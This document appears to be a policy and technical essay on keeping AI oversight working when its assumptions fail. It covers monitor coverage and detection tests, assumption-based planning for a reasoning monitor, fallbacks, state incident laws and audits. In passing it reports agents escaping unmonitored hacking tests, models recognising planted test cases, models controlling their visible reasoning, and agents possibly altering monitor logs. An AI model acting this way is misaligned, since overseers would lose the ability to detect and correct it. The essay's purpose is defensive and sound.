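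A duty to declare assumptions also gives developers a reason to leave some out, since an assumption cannot halt anything if nobody notices it. Reviewers would therefore have to look for missing assumptions as well as check the declared ones. The DeepMind review suggests this is feasible, because DeepMind had not mentioned ten of the review's 20 defeaters.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Someone who can read only a developer's published documents can find gaps in its argument, but can't discover that a monitor was mistakenly left off. The embedded evaluators that Apollo Research proposed in 2026 could find both kinds of problem, because they would test the developer's claims about monitoring from the inside, including claims about coverage, detection and trust.

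A developer might claim that its monitors cover 99% of what its agents do. An evaluator inside the company could test this by comparing the monitors' records with a separate record of every session, such as the bills for computing time. The evaluator could also examine the missing 1%, because high coverage can still leave out the sessions that matter most, such as the unmonitored hacking tests from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

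To test a claim about detection, evaluators could plant examples of bad behaviour and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 83% to 94%, provided that real misbehaviour resembles the examples. The detection rate then has to be multiplied by the share of activity the monitor covers. A monitor that covers 80% of activity and catches 90% of the misbehaviour in that activity will catch 72% overall.

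A claim about trust might be that agents cannot alter the logs that the monitor reads. If they can, good figures for coverage and detection mean little, because the worst sessions may be missing from the data. Evaluators could test the claim by checking who has permission to change the logs and by trying to change them from an agent's account.

This kind of access has some precedent. Wiblin (2026) describes a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) who spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a model could get away with a rogue deployment. The outside investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident is another precedent, but it did not cover whether safeguards worked, which embedded evaluators would test.

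Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine how a developer trained a model. Its proposed "training-run assessments" would cover intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming. This argument is strongest when a model has learned to recognise tests, because an earlier version may have shown the problem more openly.

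Embedded evaluators would still depend on the company, which would decide what they could see and publish and whether to invite them back. A contract that let them publish any conclusions they reached would make them less dependent. As they got to know the staff, they might also come to share the staff's beliefs, so the company should not treat them as a substitute for reviewers who have never worked there.

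### Whether safety cases make people safer

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objects that people writing a safety case set out to argue that a model is safe, which harms their judgement. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, which collects experts' opinions, quotes this objection alongside a more favourable view from Joshua Clymer, who has written about how to build such cases. Clymer says that working on them improved understanding of the risks, such as the risk that a failure is too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

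Feakins and colleagues partly agree with Greenblatt. They think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and they change what they build as they learn about hazards. An aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. By contrast, published work on AI safety cases mostly concerns evidence gathered once the model exists, when the developer already wants to release it.

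Their reply shows how developers could reduce the bias but not remove it, since an engineer who starts early can also become attached to a design. Having reviewers try to prove the opposite is a more direct remedy. DeepMind's paper supports both sides to some extent, since it identifies ten defeaters in its own argument and then keeps the conclusion.

The other main criticism is that a safety case can give false assurance. A long, orderly document can persuade a manager or regulator who has not understood it, a result safety engineers call "paper safety". AI makes this easier because a model can write a coherent case that nobody at the company has thought through. A model that helped write or review its own safety case could also shape the document to win approval.

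Barrett and colleagues propose requiring decision-makers to show that they understand the case. Decision-makers would explain it, predict what the system would do in new circumstances, challenge the argument, and record what they did not understand and whether it mattered. The team has designed tests for this but has not yet tried them on anyone. Writing the tests made the team's members notice gaps in their own understanding, even though they had built the case.

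There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in any industry, although practitioners mostly think they work. Engineering methods may also transfer badly to a system that might try to defeat them, for example by behaving better during inspections, which a bridge cannot do. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have usually kept safety and security cases separate, and that attempts to combine them have run into practical difficulties.

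Greenblatt prefers risk reports, in which a company describes the dangers it has found without having to conclude that the model is safe. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, Greenblatt suggests that a very demanding standard might limit a company's total existential risk to 0.25% over its lifetime. Spread over 20 major models, that is about one in 8,000 for each. Evidence like DeepMind's could not support such a figure, so a company held to it would have to stop or exaggerate.

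A risk report is the more honest format when the evidence is weak, and reviewers can search it for defeaters in the same way. But a risk report does not oblige a company to hold back a model, whereas a regulator can refuse a safety case, though this difference matters only if someone is willing to refuse. Greenblatt worries that researchers are designing safety-case tests that would not change what anyone does, even if the results indicated danger. Outsiders cannot tell whether a different result would have delayed DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

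## How oversight can be designed to survive a wrong assumption

Even careful reviewers will miss some false assumptions, and other assumptions will become false after the review. A developer can prepare by deciding how it would notice that an assumption had failed and what it would do next. Military planners have a method for this, called assumption-based planning.

### Assumption-based planning

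RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method for the US Army, whose planners were trying to look up to 30 years ahead. They had been extrapolating current trends to a likely future and planning for that. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, argued that no single future is very likely in uncertain times. Planners should start instead with something they can know, which is what their current plan takes for granted. The method has five steps:

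1. Find the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
2. Ask which of them could fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would clearly show an assumption weakening.
4. Take shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the last two steps with an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage before an important evening is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

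The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar reports that all four of the main US armed services have used it, along with companies, universities and a large water district. In late 2000, its users told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Stories like this come from the people who developed the method, and Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody could prove its value in the short term. Even following one plan for years would not prove it without a competing plan run alongside. The method is best treated as a checklist that makes it harder to forget something.

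### The five steps applied to a monitor that reads reasoning

Suppose a company has 500 coding agents that can change its live software without human approval. It allows this because a monitor reads their chain of thought and can halt a session. In tests, the monitor caught 90% of planted misbehaviour.

The company first lists what this arrangement assumes: agents write down the thinking behind a harmful change, the monitor recognises it, the logs are complete, and staff can undo a bad change within an hour. If any of these were false, the company would have to withdraw some of the agents' access. Dewar suggests showing such a list to an outsider and saying it is everything the planners could think of, because a fresh reader often adds something obvious. Here, an outsider might ask what happens when the supplier replaces the model.

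The second step is to ask which assumptions could fail in the next year. The company controls its logs, but it has little control over what the agents write. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied two warning signs: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning says. Models could do more without written reasoning when initial training had made them better at predicting text, or after some design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what their reasoning says. These are ordinary ways to improve a model, so the company should expect its assumption about the agents' written reasoning to weaken with each upgrade.

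As a signpost, the company could test the monitor on 100 planted cases a month and act if it catches fewer than 85. If the true detection rate is still 90%, this rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the rate has dropped to 80%, the rule misses the drop about 13% of the time. With 400 cases and the same 85% threshold, both error rates are below 1%.

Dewar and colleagues also want signposts that are hard to fake. They were thinking of opponents who send false messages, but a model that recognises planted cases could cause the same problem by reasoning more openly in them. The company therefore needs a second signpost that does not rely on planted cases, such as the share of real sessions with almost no written reasoning.

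The company's shaping actions can include choosing agents that reason in text, paying for longer reasoning, and asking the supplier for notice of changes. The company has little influence over how the supplier trains the model, so the hedging actions matter more.

To find hedging actions, planners imagine that the assumption has already failed. If the company responded by having people approve every change, the work would keep 104 people busy for eight hours a day, assuming each agent makes 20 changes a day and each approval takes five minutes. A more realistic fallback would let the agents work on a copy of the software and send people only the 500 most urgent changes, which five or six reviewers could handle. The company would have to choose and train these reviewers beforehand.

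The company can decide what to do now and what to leave for later by asking three questions from Dewar and colleagues: how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the response would take. Removing the agents' access takes minutes, so the company can wait for a signpost. Building and testing a monitor that reads only actions might take four months. If a new model could arrive with one month's notice, the company should start building immediately. By this standard, OpenAI was late with GPT-6 Astra, because it was still looking into replacements for the lost monitorability when it released the model.

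### Designs with some evidence behind them

The best direct evidence supports combining different kinds of safeguards. In Yang's test, an AI judge and a set of fixed rules together missed far fewer harmful actions than two AI judges did, though this was a single test. A second safeguard needs upkeep and adds false alarms. If two monitors each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless actions, and they rarely flag the same ones, reviewers get almost twice as many false alarms as from one monitor.

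Developers and governments can also track the properties that oversight needs. Taylor and colleagues have done this in UK AISI's pre-release tests of models, which let them report in December that many of the properties were weakening. Tracking takes fewer resources than most safeguards and can detect a change, but it protects people only if the results affect decisions. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended in January that developers make monitorability a key metric in development and release decisions. It is hard to say what value of the metric should stop a release, though, because the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges.

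A fallback can limit what a system may do when its monitor gets worse. AISI restricted work after its July incident and later resumed it, but had not planned that response in advance. OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after severe alerts is closer to a planned fallback.

A fallback is expensive if it responds to false alarms. Suppose that restricting the 500 agents costs $80,000 a day in lost work, and that a weakened monitor would add $100,000 a day in expected damage, all of which the restriction would prevent. If r is the chance that an alarm is real, restricting the agents is worthwhile when

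r × 100,000 > 80,000,

so when r is above 80%. If the monitor has a 10% chance of having weakened, then after an alarm from the 100-case test

r = (0.1 × 0.87) / (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 71%,

which is too low. With 400 cases, r is above 99%. Better tests can therefore make a strict fallback affordable. After an alarm from 100 cases, the company could also restrict only the riskiest work while it runs 300 more.

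Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose a similar division by risk. An agent would take low-risk actions automatically, a person would confirm medium-risk ones, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. Their paper is a perspective piece, so it supports the idea with argument rather than experiments. Some designs go further and assume the system itself is hostile, so that safety doesn't depend on its good behaviour.

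Somebody also needs the authority to use the fallback. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on an analysis of leading developers by researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. The researchers found a named role in public documents that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw the model. A company may have given someone this job privately, but if it hasn't, staff could spend the first hours of an emergency working out who is allowed to act.

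### Designs that are still mostly proposals

Goemans and colleagues recommended setting thresholds well below the danger level, but nobody has a reliable way to choose the margin. Suppose attackers can get 15 points more out of a model than evaluators can, and that a model is dangerous once attackers can reach 60 points. Evaluators should then require safeguards at a measured score of 45. Suppose also that scores rise by five points a month. If attackers actually have no advantage, the safeguards begin three months before they are needed. If their advantage is 25 points, the model is dangerous for two months before the safeguards begin. The second error is plausible, since better tools once raised a model's score on a hacking test by far more than 25 points.

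An expiry date on a safety claim limits how long an error can last. If an assumption has a 3% chance of failing each month, the chance that it has failed is 9% after three months and 31% after a year. California requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a yearly review could miss a whole model.

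Retesting oversight after every important change would help catch assumptions that are no longer true. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, a monitor may evaluate a new model against the old one's behaviour until somebody updates its rules. Staff may also remove rules that have never flagged anything real, or let exceptions to permissions accumulate. Each decision can seem sensible even as it reduces the safety margin.

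Medical regulation offers a partial precedent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans for AI devices that change after release. In each plan, the maker sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will check them. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, but none that used generative AI, so its experience is with much narrower systems.

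Retesting takes time as well. If a full test takes ten working days and the developer changes its system every month, testers spend about half their time on retests. They would save time by running a short test after each change and a full one only when the short test gives a different result, provided that the short test covers the ability that changed.

Another proposal is for developers to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues want developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, expect monitoring of reasoning to matter more for public safety and national security as AI takes on higher-stakes work. A developer could promise not to use certain designs, or to limit training on text from other models. Pachocki and colleagues found that how well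 a model predicts text also affects monitorability, but no developer is likely to promise to make its models worse at this. Commitments could probably slow the loss of monitorability but not prevent it, and they would reduce performance somewhat.

### Incident reports and audits

A developer that discovers a false assumption may prefer not to disclose it. Three American states have passed laws that require some disclosure. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, is already in force. The reporting duties in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) begin on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on the same day, though some of its duties start a year later.

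| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Large developer sends the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
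| Large developer hires an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| State publishes or sends lawmakers its first yearly report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

When a reporting deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. In California, the 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This difference could have mattered in the Hugging Face case, if it had been a reportable incident, because OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised activity weeks before the company understood what it meant.

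It may not have been reportable. California and Illinois count four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
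- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so probably only the last definition could apply, and lawyers could dispute almost every part of it. If a monitor merely lost half its ability to detect misbehaviour, the developer would have no incident to report under these definitions.

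The summaries of internal risks are more promising for this purpose. In California and Illinois, a large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight, so a developer that assesses this risk honestly could report a weakened monitor before anyone is harmed. The developer would still have to notice the problem.

Other developers would learn little from either kind of report. The public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and even lawmakers may receive redacted copies (CalMatters, 2025). The state's yearly report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Secrecy protects sensitive details, but it could also keep a company from learning that the kind of monitor it uses has failed elsewhere.

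Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. Auditors will see unredacted documents, check compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and describe any material deviations. An auditor could find, for example, that a developer had skipped a retest its framework promised. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

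An auditor could also examine the developer's safety claims, because the same section of the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could therefore pass the audit while relying on a false assumption that most of its industry shares.

A yearly audit is also slow, and the audit requirement starts in 2028, later than when the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Internal auditors who report to the board could check more often, though they would still work for the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* argues that they could provide deeper assurance than most outside checks.

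### Continuous supervision

A supervisor could check whether an assumption is true as well as whether the company followed its own rules. The supervisors that Wills proposes would work much as bank supervisors do, gathering information continuously and using their discretion to act on it. They could observe internal meetings, give informal advice and, if necessary, require changes. A supervisor who saw a monitor's detection rate falling could step in before an incident occurred.

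The same discretion could lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. Developers pay far more than governments, so supervisors may lack expertise or become too deferential to the companies they oversee. Supervisors' access to confidential information would also make them a target for hackers. Wills thinks these problems are manageable, but the case for supervision relies on experience in banking, aviation and other industries. Supervisors who use a developer's own measurements could also repeat its mistakes.

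New York has taken a step in this direction. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office, funded by developer fees, that can enforce the law and issue rules. Wills's supervisors would have much broader powers than this office. Britain has chosen a voluntary approach for now. In UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it wants to help the industry develop best practice and is not seeking to impose requirements.

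Of these legal tools, supervision looks best suited to catching a false assumption early. It is also the least tested for AI and depends the most on how good the supervisors are.

### Competition and the assumptions behind a fallback

A cautious company pays the full cost of a fallback but may get only part of the benefit. Suppose $30,000 of the $100,000 in expected daily damage would fall on the company with the coding agents, and the rest on its customers and others. Even if the alarm is certainly real, the company loses money by spending $80,000 a day to prevent the damage, although society gains. A competitor that ignores the alarm can offer lower prices.

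OpenAI accepts that companies can't solve this alone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among leading developers, and for government measures that change their incentives, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. OpenAI says it will offer concrete proposals on pacing soon. A legal duty on every large developer would remove much of the disadvantage, at least among companies the law can reach.

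Fallbacks also rest on assumptions, and Dewar warns that a plan for dealing with one threat can introduce new ones that the planners overlook. A monitor that reads only actions depends on harmful actions looking harmful, human approval depends on reviewers recognising bad work, and limits on access depend on the system being unable to break through them. The last assumption is a particular concern because improvements that make a model's reasoning less informative may also make it better at hacking, so the limits could weaken just when a company starts to rely on them.

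A company should ask whether whatever made its monitor fail would also defeat its fallback. If the agents have only begun to write shorter reasoning, removing their access to live software may be enough. If they have also become much better at hacking, the company may need to move them to machines with no connection to its network, or stop them altogether. Stopping them requires the fewest assumptions about the agents, but it costs the most and still depends on staff being able to switch them off. The company could check this in an hour-long rehearsal, which would cost about $3,300 even if its restrictions cost $80,000 a day.
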